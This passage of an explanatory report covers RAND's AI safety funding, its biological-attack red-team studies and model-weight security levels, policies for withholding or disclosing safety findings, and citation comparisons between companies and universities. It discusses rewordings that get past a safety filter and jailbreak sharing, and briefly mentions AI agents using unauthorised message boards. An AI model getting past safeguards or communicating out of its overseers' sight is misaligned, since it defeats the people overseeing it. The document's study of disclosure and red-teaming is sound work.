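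| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12.4% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 11.9% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10.0% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 3.9% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| State and local government | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Foreign governments and international bodies | 11.8 | 2.5% |
| Other non-profit organisations | 8.3 | 1.8% |
| Universities | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Other | 3.5 | 0.7% |
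| Private sector | 2.9 | 0.6% |

The six federal lines add up to $334.2 million, or 71%. Contributions and foundations together provided $91.4 million (19%), more than 30 times as much as the private sector.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, its audited accounts, show that 92% of its revenue from US contracts and grants, which excludes gifts, came from federal agencies. They also report $96.7 million in contributions, up from $32.7 million the year before. The accounts record an unconditional multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it, which probably explains part of the gap between the $96.7 million and the $59.2 million in the table. Donors restricted the timing or purpose of about three-quarters of the $96.7 million.

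RAND is therefore still mainly a government contractor, but philanthropy has become much more important to it. The table doesn't show how either kind of money is divided between subjects. RAND names every client and donor that provided at least $100,000, but doesn't say how much each gave. Someone studying how money influences its AI research has to start from the funding statements in individual reports.

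### Who pays for the AI work

Two centres at RAND produce much of its published work on advanced AI. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology works on technical risks and how to reduce them, and the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence studies how very capable AI could affect relations between countries. The first was formerly called the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation AI Policy Research*, and older grants use that name.

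One such grant was a gift of $6 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he wished. He gave it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. That choice was unsurprising, because a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had recommended the gift and Open Philanthropy categorized it under risks from advanced AI.

The geopolitics centre depends just as much on gifts. In July 2026 it published a paper by RAND scientist Brian Jackson on how firms and governments could cope if damaging AI accidents became routine. His recommendations include keeping ways to run power grids and communications without AI, and being able to find out quickly what went wrong. RAND paid for the work, which no government agency commissioned, from its own operating income and from gifts made or recommended by seven donors, including Coefficient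 Giving, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge.

RAND earns most of its revenue from federal agencies, so the operating income it spends on research of its own choosing presumably includes some fees from public contracts. Taxpayers therefore help fund this research indirectly, but no official chose the question or had a client's right to withhold the answer.

The private sector's 0.6% also understates the links to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of RAND's listed donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures and much of Coefficient Giving's work, also invested early in Anthropic. These investments are a conflict of interest when RAND recommends rules for the whole industry, because the rules could help or hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. They aren't a sign of bad faith, since people who fear an AI disaster may well back a company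 that promises to be careful.

### The dispute over the 2023 executive order

These connections became a political problem in 2023. In June, Matheny warned the House science committee that the United States could lose its lead in AI after a major accident, much as accidents had set back nuclear power. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share the results of their safety tests.

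Politico reported in December that RAND staff had played a large part in the order, sending recommendations and commenting on drafts. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Some RAND employees were uneasy about the connection and had raised it at a staff meeting. Critics thought a few wealthy donors, many of them close to the effective altruism movement, were using a trusted institution to turn their concern about distant catastrophes into federal policy.

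Matheny was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, an AI developer. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. He stepped down that December to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic.

The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency, which was setting up an AI safety institute and planned to fund outside research. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose whom to fund. They also argued that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not faced proper criticism from other experts. According to press reports, RAND was one of the intended partners.

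RAND answered that its job is to give policymakers research and advice, and that its donors do not decide what it finds. Its reports still say that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The claim is plausible, and none of the reporting showed a donor changing a conclusion. But it does not cover the choice of questions, which RAND itself says depends largely on clients and grant-makers. A donor who pays for ten studies of AI catastrophe and none of faulty benefits software affects what policymakers in Washington hear, even without changing any report. Government sponsors have the same influence, and an agency such as the Air Force is unlikely to commission a study of whether the country needs it.

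The committee's complaint about quality was too sweeping in RAND's case, because RAND has its reports reviewed. The committee's point about self-reference has some merit. Asad Ramzanali, who reviewed Jackson's paper on AI accidents, works at Vanderbilt University, not RAND, but he had co-written a RAND paper on a similar subject four months earlier, and Jackson cites his work several times. He may have been the best-qualified person available, but a reviewer less connected to the work would have been more likely to question assumptions he and Jackson shared. RAND did print his name, which journals rarely do.

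President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so whatever influence RAND had on it did not last long.

### Two assessments of biological risk

The best evidence that RAND is independent of its AI donors is a null result. In the summer of 2023, many specialists feared that language models could already help people plan biological attacks. That October, RAND published preliminary observations that the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that might help with planning. Newspapers reported this as a warning.

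Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They assigned small teams to play attackers in fictional scenarios. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts then scored how workable each plan was.

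The scores with and without a language model did not differ significantly, and the experts found serious flaws in both groups' plans. The models' worrying answers mostly matched information already available online. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

The main comparison involved only about a dozen teams, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also tested models that developers soon replaced. But RAND published a reassuring result even though donors who worry about AI catastrophe had helped pay for the study, as one would hope from an organisation whose donors do not control its findings.

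Brent and McKelvey were much more worried in a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that developers' safety tests relied on the mistaken assumption that a novice with a chatbot would fail because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. They thought that much of this knowledge can be written down. They questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that all three could guide a user through a difficult piece of laboratory work with a virus.

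The two publications are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Mouton and colleagues measured whether people wrote better plans with AI, while Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models could tell people, without having novices follow the advice. Brent and McKelvey also used newer models, which may have been more capable.

The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues has since tested part of the disagreement. Its null result, though not conclusive, suggests that good written guidance is not enough for most novices in eight weeks. A person with some training might get more out of the same answers. RAND's 2024 method remains useful because it compares people with and without AI, as a claim about added risk requires. Brent and McKelvey's argument is a good reason to repeat such experiments with each generation of models, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments about what people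 can do.

### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is probably RAND's most useful report for developers. Most other protections for a model depend on keeping its weights secure, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Nevo and colleagues interviewed specialists in security and AI, studied past attacks and identified 38 ways someone could steal the weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or planting hardware.

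They then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A skilled individual or small group making a limited effort |
| 3 | A criminal organisation or a malicious insider |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber service in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

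In the report, Nevo and colleagues proposed specific measures for each level. Some are cheap, such as storing fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them, but others barely exist yet. The researchers concluded that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

The levels gave companies, officials and critics a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to them in its own safety framework. An auditor could check a company's claim to have reached level 3 against a list of measures, which isn't possible with a vague promise of "strong security". This matters because the public knows so little about companies' security, the subject on which they did worst in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

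One limit of the framework is that it relies on expert judgement, because researchers can't have a foreign intelligence service test all 38 methods. It also focuses on theft of model weights and does little to address secret tampering, in which an attacker plants malicious text in a model's training data.

### When would $10 billion be worth it?

In 2026 RAND researchers examined whether a national public investment of $10 billion in making AI trustworthy could be justified. That sum would exceed the NSF's entire budget for 2026. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on a public debate site, summarises the method as a break-even analysis under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

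A break-even analysis avoids having to predict how well the research will work. It asks instead how well the research would have to work to be worth the money. If the only benefit is a lower chance of one disaster, the calculation is:

required reduction in probability = cost of the research ÷ cost of the disaster

The figures below are illustrations, not RAND's estimates.

| Cost of the disaster | Required reduction in its probability |
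|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

For a $1 trillion disaster, the research would have to cut the probability by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%. Economists usually discount future losses. At a rate of 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss ten years from now is equivalent to about $744 billion today, so the research would have to cut the probability by about 1.3 percentage points.

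Better research could also pay off even if it prevented no disasters. Suppose hospitals and banks adopted AI sooner because they had good reason to trust it, and this added $3 billion a year to the economy. The investment would pay for itself in a little over three years, before discounting.

This is a sensible way to discuss spending when people disagree about the risk. For someone who puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at only 0.5%, removing the whole risk would save $5 billion on average, so research aimed solely at that disaster could not be worth $10 billion. But a large enough imagined loss makes almost any programme look worthwhile. If the loss were $10 trillion, the research would only have to lower the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to verify. The analysis can show that a small reduction in risk would justify the spending,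 but it takes other evidence to show that a particular programme would achieve that reduction. RAND would also be a natural candidate for some of the research money, whoever paid for the analysis.

### Canary

RAND's largest known project on testing AI models is Canary, a collaboration with METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR has experience testing what AI agents can do on their own, and RAND works on misuse, especially in biology. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny calls the collaboration the first RAND project to assess frontier systems while they are still in development.

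The money comes from the Audacious Project, which is housed at TED and raises large sums from philanthropists. METR announced the funding on 9 October 2024. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of that announcement, puts the total at about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, which would leave roughly $21 million for RAND. Longterm Wiki gives only $10 million for the whole project, but it is further from the source. Over three years, $38 million is nearly $13 million a year, slightly more than Congress lets NIST spend on its centre for testing AI models.

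Canary aims to make it possible, by 2027, for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety tests before release. The partners planned to develop better tests, run them on new models and share what they learned. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the partners had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and their methods had helped government testers.

These are the funder's claims about a project it chose to support, and its page gives no results to check them against. METR's published assessments are better evidence that the money produced something, although METR has other donors. The word "any" also makes the aim ambitious, because donors can pay for tests and for people to run them but can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

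### Is this government-funded foundational research?

For most of RAND's published AI safety work, the phrase is wrong about the funding and only partly right about the kind of research.

| Work | Main source of money | Foundational? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team study of biological attack planning (2024) | Gifts and RAND's own income | The method is; the result was about particular models |
| *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) | Gifts | Yes; any developer can use the levels |
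| Brent and McKelvey's assessment (2025) | Gifts and RAND's own income | No; an argument about current models |
| Jackson's paper on AI accidents (2026) | RAND's own income and seven named donors | No; policy advice |
| *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) | Gifts and RAND's own income | Partly; a general model of how people choose AI systems |
| Canary (from 2024) | The Audacious Project and RAND's discretionary funds | Yes, where it develops tests that others can reuse |

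This work is better described as philanthropically funded research by a government contractor. The government's part still matters, because RAND has gained staff and contacts through decades of classified work that a new institute would struggle to match. Donors benefit from a reputation built largely with public money, since a report on how foreign spies might steal a model is more believable when it comes from people who have worked with counterintelligence officers.

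RAND also does AI work for clients. Its clients in 2025 included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and DARPA. Some of that work may concern safety, but RAND's client list doesn't show what they bought, and clients can keep the results private.

Federal science spending does not fund most of RAND's public reports on AI safety, so cutting it would not necessarily stop them. The reports might stop if Coefficient Giving and a few like-minded donors decided to stop funding them, even in a year when RAND's government revenue rose.

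## When are safety findings withheld or shared only in private?

RAND's military clients can keep its results private. AI companies, government institutes and individual researchers also withhold some of what they learn about safety, for four main reasons.

| Reason for withholding a finding | Example | When the reason runs out |
|---|---|---|
| It could help someone do harm | Answers from a model that explain how to grow a dangerous virus | When defences exist or the information is public anyway |
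| It exposes a weakness that nobody has fixed | A rewording that gets past a safeguard | When the developer fixes the weakness |
| It reveals a commercial secret | How much computing power a company used in training | When rivals know it or no longer care |
| It embarrasses the holder | Staff ignored an early warning | It was never a good reason |

Outsiders often can't tell why a company withheld a finding, because several reasons usually apply at once. Suppose a company finds that its model helps with cyberattacks if a user asks in a certain way. The wording would help criminals, the company hasn't fixed the flaw, the test might reveal how the safeguard works, and the company has been advertising that safeguard. To judge which reason mattered most, an outsider would have to see the withheld finding. Whether the company publishes after fixing the flaw is one clue, but outsiders can only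 check this if they know the flaw existed.

Even a fairly open company can withhold safety information. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Vishwarupe and colleagues chose because they know of no more cooperative case. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk report remain redacted, and outsiders can't reproduce the main safety claims.

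### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It also wanted to start a debate about what researchers should publish. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

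OpenAI used what it called a staged release for GPT-2. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this allowed time between releases to study risks and benefits. *GPT-2*, OpenAI's announcement of the final release, reports findings from nine months of study. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small increase from the August version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

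OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since other developers had released larger models by November without obvious disaster. Several outsiders had also reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET. One of them, Connor Leahy, said he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. OpenAI could therefore keep the model from the public only while others were unable to reproduce it or chose not to release their copies.

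When OpenAI delayed the full release of its model, many machine-learning researchers suspected that it wanted publicity, and complained that they couldn't check its work without the model. People in AI policy mostly approved. The delay had few drawbacks and gave outside researchers time to study misuse before the full release. That made it a reasonable experiment in how to release a model, though it is poor evidence that secrecy protects the public.

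### Non-disclosure by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s. Its *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) set out a policy of keeping most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it would be safe to publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable but no faster. MIRI didn't know whether its own discoveries would be like that or like probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern machine learning, a use nobody could have predicted. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider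 whether each idea was safe to publish. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, get criticism from outside scientists and show donors what they were paying for.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that its main undisclosed project had "largely failed". The project sought foundations for AI other than gradient descent, the standard way of training models by many small corrections. Soares was unsure whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, and outsiders can't judge whether criticism would have helped, because they haven't seen the work. MIRI seems to have been able to bear the financial cost, since it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

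Other researchers know that MIRI's project failed but not what MIRI tried, so they could repeat the same work. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team described its failed experiment with sparse autoencoders in enough detail for a critic to argue that the team had tested the wrong thing. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably now take priority over research.

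MIRI's fear was understandable, but its policy never required staff to reconsider unpublished results. Setting a review date for each result would have allowed MIRI to keep its closed meetings and still publish its failures eventually.

### Disclosure with a deadline

Computer security researchers have a well-tested compromise for unfixed weaknesses, called coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, sometimes through an emergency response team that handles such reports.
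2. The researcher sets a publication date or agrees one with the company. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
3. The company confirms the flaw and fixes it.
4. The researcher publishes on the agreed date even if the company has not finished, though researchers sometimes grant extensions.

The deadline matters because attackers may find the flaw before the company fixes it. Suppose they have a 2% chance of finding it each week, and the company takes 8 weeks to fix it with a deadline but 30 weeks without one. The chance that attackers find it before the fix is about 15% with the deadline (1 − 0.98⁸) and about 45% without it (1 − 0.98³⁰). Immediate publication would certainly reveal the flaw to them. In this example, a short period of secrecy protects users better than immediate publication or open-ended secrecy.

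Coordinated disclosure suits AI less well. A developer can block one wording of an attack and still leave many similar ones working. The same attack may work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to warn them all, and each extra recipient could leak it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no fix will reach every copy. Users aren't warned before the deadline, so they keep relying on a broken safeguard, and the researcher may not think to warn every affected developer.

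### Redacted reports and vetted reviewers

Redaction works better when whoever holds the findings writes a complete report, marks each removal with a reason, and lets an outsider compare the full and redacted versions. The outsider can then state publicly whether the removals change the conclusions, as METR and Redwood did in their report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's policy from April 2026 commits it to keeping redactions to a minimum and giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. Redaction doesn't help engineers at other companies who need the missing detail to fix the same flaw, or researchers who want to repeat the test.

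Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to make confidential review a normal part of publishing. An author who claims that a frontier model is safe enough would first list each such claim and the evidence for it. The evidence would be public by default. If publishing it would create a serious risk, a panel of five to seven people would inspect it in private and state publicly whether the evidence was adequate. Its members would be staff of government AI institutes and academics without ties to AI companies. They would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years.

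If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, the author would have to weaken the claim. The author could still mention the work as background, but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. This rule gives companies a reason to open their files, since they otherwise couldn't publish the conclusion they want.

The pilot would handle at most five papers a year, very few compared with the 744 safety papers that the three leading conferences accepted in 2025, though many of those contain no claim of this kind. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that few people are qualified to sit on the panel and that some have links to the companies they would judge. The pilot would leave out critics without the right credentials and most researchers in countries without an AI institute.

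The rule also does nothing about failures that nobody mentions, because it can only weaken a company's claim that a safeguard works.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also tell each other things they don't tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, had six members in June 2026, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and between firms.

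The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems or tamper with its models; and dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. A member that finds a new jailbreak, for example, can send the details to the others, who can try it on their own models and block it before it spreads.

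The earlier two-company example shows why companies might accept this. In that example, a company lost 3 points by disclosing publicly, and its rival gained 4. If a company lost only 1 point by telling just its rival, two companies that both shared would each gain 3. Each could still do better by receiving the other's findings without sharing its own, but the other could then stop sharing with it. The public would gain less than the 5 points it got from public disclosure, because it would benefit only through safer products.

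In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The claim is plausible, but it is the Forum's own account of its members' private exchanges.

The Forum leaves out smaller companies and non-members such as xAI and China's Moonshot AI, even though a jailbreak may work on their models too. Academics and the public are also outside the agreement. Governments may hear about a finding if a developer chooses to tell them, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer legal protections to encourage such sharing. The brief also distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting. The Forum is useful for quickly fixing flaws that members'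 models have in common, but it is a poor substitute for mandatory reports because its members decide what to share.

### The disclosure ladder

Navaie combines several of these options in a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. In the report's first example, a developer's filter cut successful requests for help with cyberattacks from 40 in 100 to 5 in 100. Suppose a university team finds a way to reword the requests so that 60 in 100 succeed.

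| Level | What Navaie's ladder requires | What the university team would do |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Release the code, data, test procedure and overall results, with a summary of the uncertainties | Publish everything, including the rewordings |
| L1: public with redactions | Remove the parts that would help an attacker and record why | Publish the 60% result and the scoring method, without the rewordings or the model's answers |
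| L2: controlled access | Give sensitive material to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Let a government institute and another laboratory repeat the test |
| L3: delayed release | Announce the finding's existence and the reason for delay, then release the material when the risk falls | Announce a serious flaw in the filter and name a date or condition for publishing the details |

Material at L3 eventually becomes public, while material at L2 may not, so the levels are not a strict scale from open to secret. They work best in combination. For example, on day 1 the team could announce that it had found a flaw (L3), warn the developer, and give the rewordings to a government institute (L2). On day 45, the developer reports a fix, and the institute repeats the test and finds that only 6 requests in 100 now succeed. The team then publishes its result (L1) but withholds the rewordings because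 a rival's filter has the same flaw. When the rival has fixed its filter on day 120, the team publishes everything (L0).

Navaie proposes that a committee, rather than the researchers alone, decide what to withhold. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would name the members and the type of material withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new.

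This procedure makes it hard for a company to disguise embarrassment as a concern about misuse, because "our customers would be angry" does not answer a question about misuse. It works less well for commercial secrets, which Navaie also intends the ladder to protect, because the committee's form covers only misuse. A company that wanted to protect a training method would have to exaggerate the danger or leave parts of the form blank, which is grounds for refusal. A separate category for commercial secrets, with its own time limit, would let companies give their real reason.

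Nobody has to use the ladder, so a company that has found a flaw in its own filter could say nothing. The ladder is therefore more useful as a condition that a journal, funder or regulator could impose than as a voluntary code.

### Does secrecy protect the public?

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that someone could use directly, such as working attack code or the rewordings in the example. Researchers can publish a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. Developers may also need weeks to fix a flaw that an attacker could exploit within hours.

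But companies also withhold much information that would be of little use to an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored an average of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data. Outsiders need this information to know whether a model's test scores are inflated, and it seems unlikely to help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that summaries of outside testing almost never explain how the company decided what level of danger would be too high.

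Companies can reasonably argue that some commercial secrecy indirectly benefits the public. METR, for example, would probably have seen much less inside four developers if it had insisted on publishing everything. This justifies giving reviewers private access, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a safeguard failed.

Temporarily withholding the details of an attack usually benefits the public, but hiding that a failure happened, how serious it was or how often it occurs usually benefits mainly the company. OpenAI could have said in May 2026 that its agents were using unauthorised message boards, and criminals would have learned nothing useful from it. The exception is a flaw so simple that announcing it would reveal how to exploit it.

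Governments should have to meet the same standard when they classify a finding. Some secrets are well justified, because testing whether a model can help design a weapon may require information about real weapons. But US Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. It also required them to set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years but up to 25 for more sensitive material. Ten years is far too long for most findings about AI models, because developers replace the models within months.

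An outsider who suspects that officials are hiding a failure has the same problem as one who suspects a company, because the evidence is secret. Inspectors general and congressional committees with security clearance can act as vetted reviewers, but they may not be able to tell the public what they found.

Officials can also withhold findings without classifying them. In June 2026, they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. That instruction is difficult to defend as protection for the public, because findings about attacks can be published without explaining how to repeat them. OpenAI's system card for Astra did this with the British institute's findings about the model's simulated attacks.

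## Whose findings reach researchers, policymakers and the public?

A safety finding can be public and still go unnoticed. Analysts usually judge whether researchers have noticed it by counting citations, the references that later papers make to it. For policymakers, they can count references in official documents or witnesses at hearings, and for the public, they can track whom journalists quote. The work on citations is by far the most developed.

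### Researchers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They compared five companies with six US universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

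Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by authorship. If a paper with 100 citations has three authors at Stanford and two at OpenAI, Stanford gets 0.6 of a paper and 60 citations, and OpenAI gets 0.4 of a paper and 40 citations. This way, an institution with only one of a paper's thirty authors doesn't get full credit for it.

| Generative AI research | Papers, adjusted | Citations, adjusted | Citations per paper |
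|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of these papers and received 60% of the citations. Microsoft had the lowest average of the five companies, but it still received slightly more citations per paper than the University of Washington, which had the highest average of the six universities, at 30. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the companies' total citations but lowers their average, which would be about 90 per paper without it.

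The table covers all generative AI research. For safety and reliability alone, the adjusted counts are 255 company papers and 438 university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues chose the 11 institutions for their prominence, so the figures don't describe companies and universities in general. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract, and it will have misclassified some. Their data also seem to lack one of the field's best-known papers, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would increase the companies' lead by raising their average from 78 to about 87. It would also raise OpenAI's own average from 278 to about 470, which shows how much an average can depend on one paper.

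The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026, IEEE Access), covers the same period and has the same totals of 9,439 and 1,178 papers. The citation figures given here come from the preprint.

Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in what this research neglects. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risk. But universities don't sell chatbots and neglected the same subjects almost as much, so a lack of data on how people use AI may be just as good an explanation. The keywords were narrow (for medicine they included "hospital" and "clinician"), so the true shares are probably higher.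 Company papers drew more attention even on subjects where companies published little. Nine company papers on medicine had a total of 1,239 citations, while 53 university papers had 880.

Two larger studies cover AI research in general. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, started from about 230,000 papers. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a final-year student project at the University of Hong Kong, used 399,881 papers from 2010 to 2021. Both studies distinguished papers written by companies alone, by universities alone and by the two together.

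| Measure | Companies | Universities | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations, papers since 2012 (Färber and Tampakis) | 83.6 | About 17 | 70 |
| Median citations at five major AI conferences (Färber and Tampakis) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of being in the year's top 10% for citations (Chow and Poon) | 19.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Chance of being in the year's top 10% for disruption (Chow and Poon) | 7.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% |

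Company papers at the five conferences averaged more than three times as many citations as university papers, but a small number of very highly cited papers account for most of that difference. The median company paper there got no more citations than the median university paper. Across all journals and conferences, company papers had a higher average and a somewhat higher median.

Chow and Poon's last measure, disruption, is about whether a paper redirects later research. If later authors cite a paper but ignore the older work it was based on, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it added to what was there. The standard index is:

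disruption = (later papers citing only the new paper − later papers citing both) ÷ all later papers citing the new paper, its sources or both

Suppose 100 later papers cite the new paper or its sources. If 50 cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the sources, the index is 0.3. If 10 cite only the new paper, 60 cite both and 30 cite only the sources, the index is −0.5.

Company papers were about twice as likely as university papers to be among the most cited but about a quarter less likely to be among the most disruptive. Chow and Poon warn that the disruption index does not measure quality. This matters for safety because a careful replication or a cheaper version of a known safeguard would normally score low, since anyone who cites it will also cite the original. All of the papers also predate ChatGPT, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a high citation count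 as proof that companies set the direction of research.

The corporate lead appears narrower in data on safety research alone, where a few companies have exceptional reach among researchers and the rest do about as well as a good university. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon published the most, 646, averaging 90 citations each. The company with the most articles had 363, averaging about 200 citations, and Microsoft had 326, averaging about 100. The next eight companies averaged between 45 and 78 citations, much like MIT (74) and Stanford (71). OpenAI and Anthropic published too few articles to be among these ten companies.

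Companies and universities also write papers together less often than one might expect. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined AI preprints on arXiv, the main preprint website in the field. Of 44,832 papers from 2025, 18,335 came only from universities, 2,594 only from companies and 7,441 from both. They could not classify the other 16,462 automatically, but checked 50 of them by hand. If those 50 are typical, about 64% of all the papers came only from universities, 9% only from companies and 28% from both.

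They then compared the share of mixed papers with what random pairing of authors would produce. If 80% of authors worked at universities and 20% at companies, and every paper had two authors, random pairing would make 32% of papers mixed. An actual share of 16% would give an index of 0.5. The real index was well below 1 in every major subfield. This is unsurprising, since people mostly write with close colleagues, but it means that many findings pass between the two groups only through publication. Joint papers had the highest typical citation count in Färber and Tampakis' data, so more collaboration might help university findings reach more researchers. The higher count may also arise because companies choose the strongest academics as partners.

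These comparisons barely cover public research. Färber and Tampakis left out government bodies and non-profit institutes, and Maganur and Kejriwal treated government email addresses as academic. Georgetown's list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, with 494 articles and an average of 51 citations. None of these studies gives a figure for RAND or the UK AI Security Institute.

### Policymakers

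Nobody appears to have measured whose findings lawmakers and officials rely on for AI safety. The nearest evidence covers public policy in general. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (2026) analysed 1.2 million government documents that cite at least one source. Government agencies wrote 80% of the about 740,000 policy publications cited, intergovernmental bodies 11%, and think tanks and other organisations 9%. The documents also cited 3.5 million academic works, but 52% of the documents cited none.

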